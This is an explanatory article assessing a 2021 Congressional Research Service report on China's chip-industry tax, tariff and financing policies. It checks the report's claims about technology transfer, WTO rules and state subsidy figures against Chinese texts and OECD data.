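# The Congressional Research Service report "China's New Semiconductor Policies: Issues for Congress" (R46767, 2021)

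## What the report is and which Chinese policies it explains

*China's New Semiconductor Policies* (2021) is a 14-page report by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the nonpartisan research staff of the US Congress. It covers the tax, tariff and financing benefits that China began to offer chip and software companies in August 2020. Karen M. Sutter, a CRS specialist in Asian trade and finance, wrote the report. She had already written notes on the US-China trade deal of January 2020, on China's export control law and on Made in China 2025, the 2015 plan to raise domestic production in advanced industries. She had also co-written a longer CRS report on the American chip industry.

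The report appeared on April 20, 2021, three weeks after the last of the Chinese measures it covers. Its first ten pages contain five short sections and a table of the criteria a company must meet to receive the benefits. A three-page appendix table summarises the policies under headings such as income tax, trade, financing and talent. Sutter notes beneath both tables that she worked from her own "informal translation" of the Chinese texts. The appendix mostly matches those texts but contains a handful of small errors, including one that doubles a tax bill.

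The report circulates in two CRS versions, marked 1 and 2, which have the same date and only trivial differences in wording, so neither covers anything after April 2021. CRS still refers readers to the report. Sutter listed it first among the related reports in *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), updated that September, and linked to it again in *Section 301 and China* (2026), a short brief from August 2026.

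Sutter's main claim is that China's state-led effort to build a chip industry is "unprecedented in scope and scale". She points to the amount of state money, the ambition to lead in every segment of the industry, the pursuit of US and other foreign know-how, and methods that she says appear to challenge global trade rules. She also argues that China ties the new benefits to technology transfer, which may break a promise it made in the 2020 trade deal.

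In the 2021 report, Sutter calls China's programme "unprecedented" but compares it very little with those of other countries. She acknowledges that other governments, including the American one, support their chipmakers, citing a 2019 OECD study and the earlier CRS report. Sutter, Sargent and Singh (2023) repeated the claim in *Semiconductors and the CHIPS Act*, this time surveying other countries. India had committed to covering half the cost of setting up a chip plant, and the US Congress had appropriated $52.7 billion for chips in 2022. Generous subsidies alone therefore do not set China apart. If the claim holds, it is because of the programme's total funding and breadth, and the 2020 policies are relevant mainly to its breadth.

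### Chips, nodes and foundries

A chip, also called a semiconductor or an integrated circuit, is a tiny device, usually made of silicon, with billions of components that process, store, sense or move data. A node is a generation of chipmaking technology, named in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). A smaller number generally means a more advanced chip. In a footnote to the 2021 report, Sutter explains the number as the length of the gate, a part of the transistor. CRS's *Semiconductors and the Semiconductor Industry* (2023), which she co-wrote, instead describes it as an industry label that no longer corresponds to anything physical on the chip. More advanced chips cost more to develop. Designing and prototyping a 28 nm chip in 2011 would have cost a firm about $51 million, compared with about $542 million for a 5 nm chip in 2020.

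A foundry makes chips that other companies design. Taiwan's TSMC is the largest, and China's leading foundry is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC). Companies that design chips but leave the manufacturing to foundries are called "fabless"; Nvidia and Qualcomm are examples.

China gives its best tax terms to plants that make chips at the 28 nm node or below. As CRS pointed out in the 2026 brief, Chinese policy treats 28 nm as advanced, while American officials usually count it among mature-node chips, which are made on older, well-established processes.

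### From the 2014 guidelines to the 2021 measures

Sutter begins her account in June 2014, when the Chinese government published guidelines for building a chip industry that would lead the world in all areas of the supply chain by 2030. To carry them out, it set up a national investment fund, known as the Big Fund. The fund was meant to support domestic companies, pay for acquisitions abroad and buy foreign chipmaking equipment. In 2015 the government included chips among the priority sectors of Made in China 2025, and in October 2019 it launched a second round of the Big Fund.

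The State Council, China's cabinet, had already issued policies to support chips and software in 2000 and 2011. Its 2020 policy kept both in force except where they conflicted with the new one. China Electronics News (2020), a Chinese trade newspaper, printed the full text of the 2020 policy with reactions from the industry. Wei Shaojun, a Tsinghua University professor and a vice-chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, told the paper that the three documents form one continuous policy.

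In March 2018 the US Trade Representative published findings against China under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the office investigate and penalise unfair foreign trade practices. The findings covered forced technology transfer, theft of trade secrets by hacking, discriminatory licensing rules and state-funded purchases of American companies. The United States then imposed tariffs, and after negotiations the two governments signed the Phase One deal in January 2020. China promised in the deal not to make technology transfer a condition of any advantage it grants.

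The document at the centre of Sutter's report, the State Council's Guofa [2020] No. 8 (the 2020 notice), came about six months later. The State Council dated it July 27, 2020, and released it on August 4, according to *China stresses high-quality development in integrated circuits and software* (2020), the Chinese government's English summary on gov.cn. The notice is a framework that left the ministries to decide who would qualify. They did much of that work in early 2021, with draft conditions for design, equipment, materials and packaging firms on February 4, two sets of import-tax rules on March 16 and 22, and rules for drawing up lists of eligible companies on March 29.

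Sutter was therefore writing before the policies were complete. She had only a draft of the February conditions, which China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology later issued in final form as *公告2021年第9号* (2021). She also expected the government to publish lists of companies, projects and materials, which were needed to tell who would benefit.

### The tax holidays

The 2020 notice has 40 clauses, and the most specific concern corporate income tax, which is normally 25% of profit in China. A chip plant that the state "encourages" pays less, or nothing, for a number of years that depends on its process node. A plant with a taxable profit of 100 million yuan a year would normally owe 25 million a year, or 250 million over ten years. The table shows what it would owe under the notice, with year 1 as the first year of the tax holiday.

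| Node of the plant | Minimum operating period | No tax | Half rate (12.5%) | Tax over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm or smaller | 15 years | Years 1–10 | None | 0 |
| 65 nm or smaller | 15 years | Years 1–5 | Years 6–10 | 62.5 million yuan |
| 130 nm or smaller | 10 years | Years 1–2 | Years 3–5 | 162.5 million yuan |
| No benefit | None | None | None | 250 million yuan |

The 130 nm plant pays no tax for two years, 12.5 million a year for the next three (37.5 million in total), and the full 25 million a year for the last five (125 million in total).

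The 65 nm row in the report's appendix is wrong. It lists only five exempt years for such plants, which would leave five years at the full rate and a tax bill of 125 million yuan. Clause 1 of the Chinese text also halves the rate for years six to ten, so the bill is 62.5 million. The Ministry of Finance announcement that put the income-tax terms into effect, *关于促进集成电路产业和软件产业高质量发展企业所得税政策的公告* (2020), repeated the half rate in the same words and was available before Sutter wrote the report. In 2023, Sutter and colleagues again listed only the five-year exemption for 65 nm plants.

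Her broader point, that China gives larger benefits for more advanced technology, still holds after the correction. But moving from 65 nm to 28 nm saves the plant in the example 62.5 million yuan over the decade, half of what her summary implies. Leaving out the half rate also obscures how much of the earlier policy remains. A representative of the chip company Huada Semiconductor told China Electronics News that the earlier policy had offered five years tax-free and five at half rate. Plants at 65 nm now get those same terms, while the full ten-year exemption at 28 nm is new.

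The appendix also leaves out the minimum operating periods. It presents the ability to carry losses forward for up to ten years as a general rule, but clause 1 limits it to manufacturers of chips at 130 nm or below.

Sutter does correctly report when the tax holiday starts, which can affect how much tax a company pays. A company that claims the benefit as an enterprise starts counting in its first profitable year. One that claims it for a single project starts counting in the year the project first brings in revenue, even if it makes no profit. Suppose a 28 nm project sells chips for two years without a profit and then earns 100 million yuan a year for ten years. If the company claims the benefit as an enterprise, it pays no tax in all ten profitable years. If it claims the benefit for the project, the two unprofitable years use up two of the ten exempt years, and it owes 25 million yuan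 in tax in each of the last two profitable years, leaving aside any losses carried forward.

Other semiconductor companies get shorter tax holidays. Those that design, package or test chips, or supply equipment, materials or software, pay no tax for two profitable years and half the normal rate for the next three. "Key" design and software firms pay no tax for five years and 10% after that. According to the Huada representative, earlier policies had barely touched equipment, materials, packaging and testing, although the industry had asked for help in those areas. The tax relief now covers every stage of production, which is perhaps the best support in the notice for what Sutter says about breadth.

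### Duty-free imports

Clauses 6 and 7 of the notice exempt chipmakers from tariffs on imported raw materials, consumables, clean-room materials, spare parts, and production equipment with its accompanying software. Makers of logic and memory chips qualify only at 65 nm or below, whereas some income-tax relief is open to plants at 130 nm. The tariff limit is 250 nm for makers of specialised chips, such as power and radio chips, and 500 nm for makers of compound chips, which use materials such as silicon carbide instead of silicon. Large projects may also pay the value-added tax on new imported equipment in instalments.

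CRS is only partly right that this relief is confined to products China cannot make itself. Sutter lists that condition first among the general terms of income tax, and in the body of the report she applies it to all "preferential tax and tariff treatment". The condition is not in the 2020 notice. It comes from the Chinese Ministry of Finance's import-tax rules of March 16, 2021, *关于支持集成电路产业和软件产业发展进口税收政策的通知*, which limit relief on materials, supplies and parts to those that Chinese producers cannot make or cannot make well enough. Income tax relief depends on other conditions. The 2020 notice exempts production equipment unless it appears on a catalogue of excluded goods.

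Much as Sutter describes, the tariff relief for materials and parts lasts only as long as the Chinese alternative is missing or inferior, so a foreign supplier loses its duty-free entry once a local rival catches up. She considers this a potential violation of China's World Trade Organization (WTO) obligations.

Sutter's appendix also contains a smaller misreading of the March rules. It names photoresists (the light-sensitive coatings used in printing circuits), masks and large silicon wafers among the goods that chipmakers may import duty-free. The rules instead let Chinese companies that make photoresists, masks or wafers import their own materials without duty. A chipmaker may still be able to import photoresist duty-free as a raw material, but the rules also subsidise the companies that would replace the foreign photoresist. This fits Sutter's picture of a state building the whole supply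 chain better than her own summary does.

According to a translation by the metals-market site SMM, *the ministry of finance and others have issued import tax policies*, the import duty relief runs from July 27, 2020, to the end of 2030, and companies could reclaim duty they had paid before the first list of eligible importers came out. Under the March 22 rules from China's Ministry of Finance, *关于支持集成电路产业和软件产业发展进口税收政策管理办法的通知* (2021), the planning agency leads in drawing up the list of eligible chipmakers, and the industry ministry does the same for duty-free materials and parts.

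### Loans, listings and exports

The financing clauses are long but specify no amounts. The State Council encourages banks to make more medium- and long-term loans to chip companies, and encourages local governments to set up schemes that compensate lenders for risk. Companies may borrow against patents, shares or unpaid invoices, and a separate clause covers bonds. Existing state investment funds are to support the industry, insurers are to buy shares in it, and regulators are to speed up their review of domestic stock listings, including those on the technology boards in Shanghai and Shenzhen.

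CRS summarises this fairly but leaves out the qualifiers. In the Chinese text, banks should increase their support for major projects only if the risks are controllable and the lending is commercially sustainable, and mergers should follow market principles. These qualifiers may not restrain a state-owned bank much. Still, the notice alone does not show that anyone received below-market finance, meaning state loans or share purchases on better terms than a private investor would give. That would take evidence of what lenders and funds did.

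Sutter writes that China is promoting exports of chips, software and information technology services with financing and insurance that could violate WTO rules on export subsidies. The clauses give this concern some support for software and much less for chips. Clause 20 allows financing and insurance for software export contracts with creditworthy foreign buyers, but leaves the lender to approve each one independently. The next clause covers chips, and the help there consists of overseas sales networks and unspecified measures by the Ministry of Commerce.

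### Research, talent and foreign companies

The research clauses list the technologies China most wants to master: high-end chips, chipmaking equipment and processes, key materials, design tools, and several kinds of software. To develop them, the State Council calls for a "new whole-nation system", a state-organised effort that draws on national research programmes. It also asks universities to expand chip courses and build microelectronics schools with companies. Selected companies may deduct 30% of what they invest in vocational education from the education surcharges they owe. Local governments are to reward leading engineers, and national talent programmes are to bring in top experts and whole teams. Sutter reads these passages as a plan to recruit abroad. That reading has some support, since the notice also provides for foreign teachers and joint training with multinational companies.

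Wei thought this was the weakest part. He told China Electronics News that the new policy worked mainly through tax and stock listings, covered innovation only in general terms, and offered few concrete measures. He also said earlier policies had taken a long time to reach companies. His criticism is a reason not to judge the policy by the length of Sutter's appendix, which gives one bullet point each to a ten-year tax exemption and an exhortation to universities. The tax and tariff clauses set rates, dates and thresholds, but most of the others give a general direction and leave ministries and local governments to decide the specifics.

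The scheme also covers foreign companies. The State Council encourages them in clause 36 to build research centres in China, and clause 38 makes the benefits available to every qualifying chip or software company established in the country, whoever owns it. The Chinese subsidiary of an American chipmaker can claim the same tax holiday as SMIC if it meets the conditions on staff, research spending and patents that the ministries set in 2021.

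## Evidence from policy texts and company cases on technology transfer

In the 2021 report, Sutter describes a "direct quid pro quo link" between technology transfer and eligibility for China's benefits. She writes that companies must transfer patents to a business in China that is legally separate from its parent. The Chinese rules partly support this. To get most of the income-tax relief, a foreign company's Chinese subsidiary must own technology itself, and patents licensed from its parent do not count. But the rules do not order the parent to transfer anything, and the tariff relief for chip manufacturers has no patent condition.

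### What a company must own and do

Every applicant must be a legal entity established in mainland China. A foreign company can easily meet this requirement through a subsidiary incorporated there, since the subsidiary is legally separate from its parent. China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), issued the list rules of March 29, 2021 with four other bodies. The rules include a form with "wholly foreign-owned" among the types of company.

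The conditions on patents and research are stricter and vary by type of company. For all the types below except chip manufacturers, Sutter used the February draft because China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology did not issue the final conditions until April 22, two days after her report appeared. Where the ministry changed a figure, the table gives the draft figure first, then the final one.

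| Type of company | Patents or similar rights | Research staff, share of employees | Research spending, share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | 8 | 50%, then 40% | 6% |
| Equipment | 10, then 5 | 20% | 5% |
| Materials | 5 | 20%, then 15% | 5% |
| Packaging and testing | 5 | 20%, then 15% | 3.5%, then 3% |
| Chip manufacturing | No number set | 20% (15% for wafers of 8 inches or less) | 2% |

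Design companies can count registered chip layouts and software copyrights towards the eight intellectual property (IP) rights they must hold. Manufacturers must own their core technology and IP, but the rules set no minimum number of patents for them.

Sutter's table of conditions gives the draft patent figures correctly, so its figure of ten for equipment makers was out of date within two days. Two other entries were wrong from the start. She writes that a packaging company's research spending must equal its total sales, but the draft required only 3.5% of sales. She also gives the minimum qualifying investment in a chip production line as $15.3 million. The March rules set it at 1 billion yuan, or about $153 million, and only for "major projects" that want to pay import VAT in instalments.

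The ministry also changed a phrase directly relevant to technology transfer. The draft required 自主知识产权, which means "independent" or "indigenous" IP and appears in Sutter's table as "independent IP rights". The final version required only IP "belonging to the company". The requirement therefore concerns who owns the technology, regardless of its origin.

The best evidence for Sutter's claim came out after she published. On May 7, 2021, China Electronics News printed the industry ministry's answers to companies' questions. The ministry said a company may count patents it owns, including exclusive patents it has bought, but not patents its parent owns and merely lets it use.

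Suppose an American equipment maker holds all its patents at home and licenses them to a Chinese subsidiary with a taxable profit of 100 million yuan a year. The subsidiary gets no tax holiday. If it owned five relevant patents and met the other conditions, it would save 25 million yuan in each of the first two years and 12.5 million in each of the next three, or 87.5 million in all. It could get the patents from its parent, develop them itself, or buy them from someone else. Researchers would also have to make up a fifth of its staff, and it would have to spend 5% of its sales on research. The company therefore has a substantial incentive to move patents and research to China.

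In its April 2021 Chinese-language tax newsletter, KPMG told companies that the March rules had raised the IP and research thresholds and advised them to plan their IP in advance. But Sutter does not identify any foreign company that moved patents to China to qualify.

### How much control the parent gives up

According to Sutter, NDRC guidance of March 31, 2021 required a distinct and independent business in China to own the patents, and ruled out simultaneous foreign ownership or control. This would make the condition much harsher, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the scheme. The ministry says that wholly owned subsidiaries may apply, but the parent of such a subsidiary also controls its patents. In its consultation on the 2022 company lists, the NDRC proposed that leading design and software companies be the "first right-holder" of the patents they submit, which leaves room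 for a second owner.

Patents are also national, so a company that has patented one invention in the United States, Japan and China holds three separate patents and can assign the Chinese one to its subsidiary while keeping the other two. Sutter is more worried that the Chinese government could use its new export control law to gain more control over technology that a Chinese entity owns. This is possible, but she gives no example of it.

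She also writes that patents submitted for review "will require government authorization", which would let officials choose the know-how that companies must transfer. This looks like a translation error. Both the draft and the final conditions refer to 已授权发明专利, the ordinary Chinese term for invention patents that a patent office has granted. Patent offices publish the patents they grant, so a company would not reveal a secret by listing one.

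Officials also have discretion in deciding which companies qualify. Under the March 29 rules, chip manufacturers and leading design and software companies must get onto a list that several agencies jointly approve. Manufacturers must also fit national planning and industrial policy, and those seeking the tax holiday must submit the names of their research staff, a list of their main processes, evidence of their equipment purchases and one or two sample sales contracts. Officials could use this process to press a foreign company for more. Ordinary design, equipment, materials and packaging companies decide for themselves whether they qualify, claim the relief and are checked afterwards. The list system was still running this year (NDRC, 2026).

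Import-duty relief for chip manufacturers is not linked to technology at all. A manufacturer must be a mainland legal entity, fit industrial policy, be able to make its products and have no recent major safety, quality or environmental violations, but it needs no patents or minimum research budget. Sutter's "quid pro quo" therefore describes the income-tax relief much better than it describes the package as a whole.

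### The Phase One promise

The legal argument rests on Article 2.3 of the Phase One deal. As Sutter summarises it, China agreed not to require or pressure companies to transfer technology in connection with investments, or as a condition of receiving an advantage. A tax holiday is an advantage, and a subsidiary gets it only if it owns IP. A company that keeps all its patents at home may therefore have to transfer some to its subsidiary or give up the tax holiday.

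China could still be in breach even though companies apply voluntarily. A company can always turn down an advantage, so if that freedom were enough to avoid a breach, China's promise about advantages would prohibit nothing.

China has better defences. The condition concerns ownership, and a subsidiary can meet it through its own research without receiving anything from its parent. A parent that does assign patents may be assigning them to a company it wholly owns. The two governments may not have meant to cover that kind of transfer, since the American complaints behind the deal were largely about pressure to share technology with Chinese partners.

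The Chinese government's position, stated by the industry ministry in May 2021, is that the policy treats domestic and foreign-funded companies alike and that companies apply voluntarily. The ministry was answering applicants, not CRS, but its statement is the closest thing to a reply. It is consistent with clause 38 of the 2020 notice, which opens the benefits to companies of any ownership. Equal treatment is a good answer to a charge of discrimination, but Article 2.3 prohibits a type of condition even if domestic companies must also meet it. The same condition can also weigh more heavily on foreign companies, because a Chinese company is likely to hold its patents in China already.

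Sutter's "may violate" fairly describes an open legal question, but her statement that the policies "require companies to transfer" IP goes too far. In August 2026, CRS still wrote that the link "may violate" the deal, and it reported no ruling. The US Trade Representative had opened in 2025 an investigation into China's implementation of the deal, but CRS listed no outcome. The deal provides for talks between the two governments and, if those fail, lets the complaining side impose penalties. It has no independent panel to decide the question.

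### World Trade Organization rules

Sutter's two WTO claims, about import relief and export subsidies, are less developed, and she cites no specific provision for either. WTO law prohibits subsidies that depend on exporting or on using domestic goods in place of imports. Duty relief for materials China cannot make sets neither condition, because it makes imports cheaper. When the relief ends, the normal tariff returns, which China may charge within the limits it has agreed to. The government plainly hopes to replace the imports, but that aim alone does not make the relief a prohibited subsidy. A complaint would need something more, such as different treatment for suppliers from different countries.

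The export financing comes closer to being a prohibited subsidy because a company needs an export contract to get it. Whether it is one would depend on the terms, for example whether a state lender charged exporters less than it paid to borrow the money itself. Neither the notice nor Sutter gives any terms.

American chipmakers have focused on other practices. In comments to the US Trade Representative on China's WTO compliance, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) listed "forced technology transfers" among forms of Chinese state support, but its detailed complaints began with rules that favour Chinese chips. It reported that regulators had told data centres to use at least 50% domestic chips, and that a draft plan gave domestic products a 20% price preference. The association's members compete with Chinese companies, so they have an interest in the outcome. Still, a quota for domestic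 chips is much closer to what WTO rules prohibit than a tax break with a patent condition is.

### The company cases

Sutter supports her argument with about a dozen company cases. Most predate the 2020 notice, and none involves a company that transferred technology to get the new tax relief. She chose them to illustrate methods that China has used, and they are evidence that those methods exist, but not of how often China uses them or whether the 2020 policies made them more common. Answering those questions would require data on which foreign-owned companies claimed the benefits and whether their Chinese subsidiaries acquired more patents from their parents after 2020 than before. Sutter's accounts of several cases are also wrong or incomplete.

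In February 2015, Qualcomm agreed to pay $975 million to end a Chinese antitrust case. Sutter writes that the terms also required it to license its essential 3G and 4G patents to Chinese companies and to enter a joint venture with the Guizhou provincial government to manufacture server chips. The settlement did include licensing terms, but they mainly changed the price and packaging of licences that Qualcomm was already selling in China. The joint venture was a separate agreement. For the venture, she cites a Qualcomm press release from January 2016, eleven months after the settlement, whose headline describes a venture to "design and sell" server chips. Qualcomm may have hoped that the venture would improve its relations with the government, but that is an inference about its motives.

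When the Dutch chipmaker NXP bought its American rival Freescale in 2015, it sold its radio-frequency power business to JAC Capital, a Chinese state-linked investor. Sutter presents the sale as forced by China's antitrust review. But the US Federal Trade Commission required the same sale in November 2015, because the merger would have combined two leading makers of these chips. NXP had already agreed in May to sell the business to JAC Capital. A Chinese buyer did acquire valuable technology, but the case is poor evidence that China used its antitrust powers to get it.

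Sutter names Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed chip group, as the bidder for SK Hynix, Fairchild, Western Digital and Micron. But the Chinese bid for Fairchild came from China Resources and Hua Capital, and Fairchild rejected it in 2016. Unigroup sought only a minority stake of about 15% in Western Digital. The Fairchild error does little to weaken her broader point, since those bidders also had state backing. However, all four attempts failed, so they are evidence of China's aims rather than of technology it obtained.

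Sutter writes that a fund with ties to the Chinese government "invested $1.4 billion" in the South Korean chipmaker Magnachip in March 2021, but the fund, Wise Road Capital, had only agreed to buy the company. According to the headline of the article she cites, a South Korean investigation was casting doubt on the takeover. The two companies abandoned the deal that December, after the US government raised national security objections.

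Sutter reports that the Shenzhen government announced a $2.3 billion investment and a 23% stake in SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. The stake was in SMIC's Shenzhen subsidiary, and the $2.3 billion was roughly the cost of the whole project, which SMIC and other investors would share. She therefore greatly overstates the city's share of SMIC. The case concerns state finance in any event and does not involve a foreign company's technology.

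The hiring of Taiwanese engineers is a more convincing example of know-how reaching China, because much of the skill of making chips comes from experience rather than patents. Sutter cites a 2019 press estimate that Taiwan had lost 3,000 chip engineers to China since 2015, and notes that SMIC's top executives included two former senior managers of TSMC. In March 2021, Taiwanese prosecutors accused Bitmain, a Chinese company that designs chips for mining bitcoin, of using front companies to recruit engineers from TSMC and the chip designer MediaTek. Most of the reported hiring came before the notice. Sutter suggests that the new staffing thresholds may push companies to recruit abroad, but the thresholds concern degrees and research jobs, and a company can meet them with Chinese graduates.

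### Open-source chip design

RISC-V is a free, public specification for the basic instructions a processor can carry out. A company that designs a processor around it does not have to license an instruction set from a firm such as Britain's Arm. Sutter writes that RISC-V and similar projects appear to have given a way to design chips to Chinese companies, including some on the US government's Entity List, which restricts exports to them. One of her sources is an article on Alibaba's XT910, a RISC-V processor.

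Other analysts agree that China values RISC-V. Sarah Stewart, head of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told a US congressional commission in *Dominance by Design* (2025) that China promotes open-source designs such as RISC-V because adoption of its own chip-design software is lagging. This can only be part of the reason, because companies still need design software to turn a RISC-V processor into a chip. RISC-V mainly replaces foreign processor designs that Chinese companies would otherwise have to license.

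CRS went further in 2026, listing open-source technology among the things that had allowed Chinese companies to design advanced chips. RISC-V does help China use foreign research, but not through the exchange that Sutter alleges. RISC-V's developers publish the specification for everyone, so a Chinese company can use it without any foreign company applying for a tax break.

### Nvidia's antitrust terms

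Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment, shows more clearly how the Chinese government can impose conditions on a foreign chip company. China's market regulator approved the purchase in 2020 on terms that, according to CRS's 2025 report on export controls, require Nvidia to let Chinese customers and distributors buy a year's supply of its graphics processors, the chips most used for artificial intelligence. CRS adds that China's terms for foreign chip companies can also include equal treatment of Chinese customers, compatibility with Chinese products, and a report to the regulator every six months.

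Nvidia had to accept these terms to get China's approval for the purchase, whereas it could have declined a tax holiday. From 2022, the US government restricted sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, which made it hard for the company to satisfy both governments. In September 2025, the Chinese regulator announced that Nvidia had violated the 2020 terms and China's antimonopoly law.

CRS interprets the finding as an attempt to make Nvidia supply more advanced chips. The timing fits, since the two governments were then arguing over which chips Nvidia could sell. But CRS also reports that China had raised security concerns about the H20, an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, and had effectively blacklisted another. China would have had little reason to do that if it only wanted more of Nvidia's chips. CRS thinks China may be holding out for better chips, or for disclosures about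 the technology. China may also have wanted to make room for its own chipmakers, or to gain leverage in the trade talks. The terms CRS describes give Chinese customers access to Nvidia's products but don't require Nvidia to transfer its patents or designs.

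## Evidence from figures on state money and chip production

Sutter supports her claim that China's chip programme is unprecedented in scale with three sums of state money: $150 billion for chips, $28.9 billion for the second round of the Big Fund, and $1.4 trillion for strategic industries. Only the $28.9 billion is the size of an actual fund. The $150 billion appears to have begun as an estimate of planned funding, and the $1.4 trillion covered far more than chips. Studies of what companies received are a better guide, and they show that Chinese chip companies get unusually large subsidies for their size, although American chip companies probably get more in dollars.

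### The $150 billion and the Big Fund

Sutter first writes that China created the Big Fund to channel about $150 billion into the industry. Two pages later, she writes that the government "has already channeled" that amount. The Big Fund alone was too small to account for $150 billion in either case.

| Round of the Big Fund | Launched | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2014 | $23 billion |
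| Second | October 2019 | $28.9 billion |
| Third | May 2024 | $47.5 billion |
| All three | | $99 billion |

The size of the first round comes from TechNode (2019), a news site that covers Chinese technology, and the size of the third comes from the technology site Tom's Hardware. These are sizes at launch, and each fund invests its money over several years. When Sutter wrote, the two existing rounds totaled about $52 billion, roughly a third of the sum she gives. With the third round, the total is still about $50 billion short of that sum.

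The $150 billion figure probably comes from a November 2015 McKinsey article, which Sutter cites for the first statement. That article could report what China planned to spend, but not what it had spent by 2021. Other parts of the state also contributed money. For example, TechNode reported that Shanghai Huali, a chip plant, received $1.8 billion from the Big Fund and $316 million from the city government. Total state investment in chips may therefore have approached $150 billion by 2021, but Sutter gives no tally. The wording CRS used in August 2026, "over $150 billion in announced state funding", is easier to defend.

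The difference between announced and received money matters for every country. The OECD's *Government support in industrial sectors* (2023) warned that it was unclear how much public money was going into Made in China 2025 or reaching particular companies. It raised much the same concern about the chip funding that the US Congress had just approved.

Much of the Chinese money is also investment rather than a gift. The Big Fund buys shares, which it can later sell. Sutter describes a 2017 deal in which a state-funded leasing company agreed to finance $1.2 billion of foreign equipment for SMIC through leases and buy-backs. Only the below-market part of such a deal is a subsidy, and it is usually much less than the amount financed.

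### The $1.4 trillion

Sutter writes that China "has allocated" $1.4 trillion to strategic industries in its national plan for 2021 to 2025. She cites *Moore's Law Under Attack* (2021), from the Washington think tank ITIF, and an August 2020 article for foreign investors about China's "new infrastructure" plan. Both came out before China adopted the five-year plan in March 2021, so neither could report an allocation in it.

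The figure had circulated since spring 2020 as an estimate of what local governments and private companies would invest by 2025 in projects such as 5G networks and data centres. It was not a state budget, and much of the investment was in things that use chips rather than in making them. Sutter doesn't say how much would go to chips, so the figure adds little to her case.

### What chip companies received from 2014 to 2018

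The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, estimates subsidies from the annual reports, financial statements and bond prospectuses of the companies that receive them. Grants are the easiest subsidies to estimate. For tax breaks, OECD staff compare the tax a company pays with what it would owe at the normal rate.

Measuring the subsidy in a loan requires more judgment because the staff must estimate what a commercial lender would have charged. They start from a risk-free interest rate and add a margin for the borrower's credit risk. If the state guarantees the loan, they add a further margin for what the company would have paid without the guarantee. If a chipmaker borrows $1 billion from a state bank at 3% and the estimated market rate is 5%, the subsidy is $20 million a year.

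Subsidies are even harder to measure when a government buys shares. The OECD counts a subsidy if the government accepts lower returns than a private investor would. But a new chip plant can lose money for years under any owner, so the estimate depends on how long a private investor would wait for returns.

The OECD used this method in *Measuring distortions in international markets*, its 2019 study of 21 companies with about two-thirds of global chip revenue. The companies together received more than $50 billion in support from 2014 to 2018. Sutter cites the study three times but does not give this total, which would have been a useful check on the $150 billion.

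Four of the 21 companies were Chinese: SMIC, Tsinghua Unigroup, Hua Hong and JCET. About a third of the money went to Intel, Samsung and TSMC, according to the OECD's 2023 summary. The four Chinese companies therefore received roughly $35 billion at most, and probably much less, since they shared the remainder with 14 other companies. That is far below $150 billion, but it does not rule out state investment on that scale, because the OECD was measuring subsidies and left out many smaller Chinese chipmakers.

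The Chinese companies stood out for the size of their support relative to sales. SMIC's support came to more than 40% of its revenue, TechNode reported, and only about 7% consisted of direct help such as grants and tax breaks. Most of the rest came through below-market finance, which made up only about a third of support across all 21 companies. Chinese authorities provided 86% of the below-market equity in the study and 98% of the below-market debt. The OECD's estimate of below-market equity, which covered six companies with government shareholders, ranged from $5 billion to $15 billion, so the size of the largest part of SMIC's support is uncertain.

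State ownership can also be hard to trace. In *China's semiconductor subsidies in comparative perspective*, Sauvage and Steidl (2022) mapped the owners behind a SMIC plant in Beijing. The owners included the Big Fund, the Ministry of Finance, the city government, China Mobile and the state tobacco company.

### The 2026 subsidy database

In June 2026, the OECD published a much larger database, MAGIC (Manufacturing Groups and Industrial Corporations). It covers grants, tax breaks and below-market loans to 525 large companies in 15 industries from 2005 to 2024. The OECD (2026) reported that Chinese companies received three to eight times as much support as companies based in OECD countries, depending on the region.

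That multiple compares subsidies as a share of sales and is an average for all 15 industries over 20 years. The gap with North America has recently been smaller. BOFIT's *OECD reports Chinese firms enjoy far more industrial subsidies* (2026), a summary by a Bank of Finland research institute, puts subsidies in 2024 at 3.1% of sales for Chinese companies, 1.2% for North American ones and about 0.5% for European ones. The Chinese rate was therefore about 2.6 times the North American one.

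The OECD found that subsidies to chip companies worldwide averaged just over 2% of sales over the whole period, but reached nearly 10% for Chinese companies in 2021 and 2022. BOFIT put the Chinese rate in recent years at over 8%. In *Recent trends in semiconductor subsidies*, the OECD reported that chip subsidies had risen relative to sales in most regions since at least 2020, but that Chinese companies still received the most relative to sales.

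American chip companies probably receive more dollars in subsidies than Chinese ones, even if they receive less as a share of sales, at least in the three kinds of subsidy that the database covers. American companies account for more than 50% of global chip shipments and Chinese ones for 4.5%, according to industry data from 2025 that Tom's Hardware reported, so American sales are at least 11 times as large. If Chinese chip companies receive 8% of their sales in subsidies, American ones receive more in total once their rate passes about 0.7%. The North American average for all 15 industries was 1.2% in 2024, and chips are among the most heavily subsidised of the 15.

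This does not mean that the US government spends more on chips than the Chinese government does, because American companies also collect subsidies abroad, including in China. Tom's Hardware reported a separate count for 2014 to 2023 in which China's support for the industry was 3.6 times that of the United States. South Korea came second with $55 billion and the European Union third with $47 billion. The count ends before most payments under the 2022 US chips law and before the third round of the Big Fund.

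MAGIC also leaves out a major part of China's support. The OECD has not yet added government share purchases, the Big Fund's main way of operating. It also does not count cheap land, which the International Monetary Fund considers a large subsidy in China, as BOFIT pointed out. These omissions support the OECD's description of its three-to-eight range as "a conservative estimate".

Whether China is an outlier also depends on what its subsidies are measured against. Goldberg, Juhasz and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, concluded that China's subsidies were significant but not exceptional given the size of its market. The OECD instead measures subsidies against companies' sales. Because China has a huge market but comparatively small chipmakers, the same subsidy looks ordinary relative to the market and very large relative to sales. Sutter's "unprecedented"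 is easier to defend as a description of how heavily Chinese chipmakers rely on the state than of how much China spends.

### Chinese objections to the database

China's commerce ministry called the OECD's findings "one-sided and arbitrary", as Li (2026) reported in *Why China is defending industrial subsidies against ‘one-sided’ OECD report*. The ministry objected that the OECD had no unified definition of a subsidy and departed from the WTO consensus. It also accused the OECD of attributing Chinese companies' growing market share solely to subsidies and ignoring their scale, efficiency and technology.

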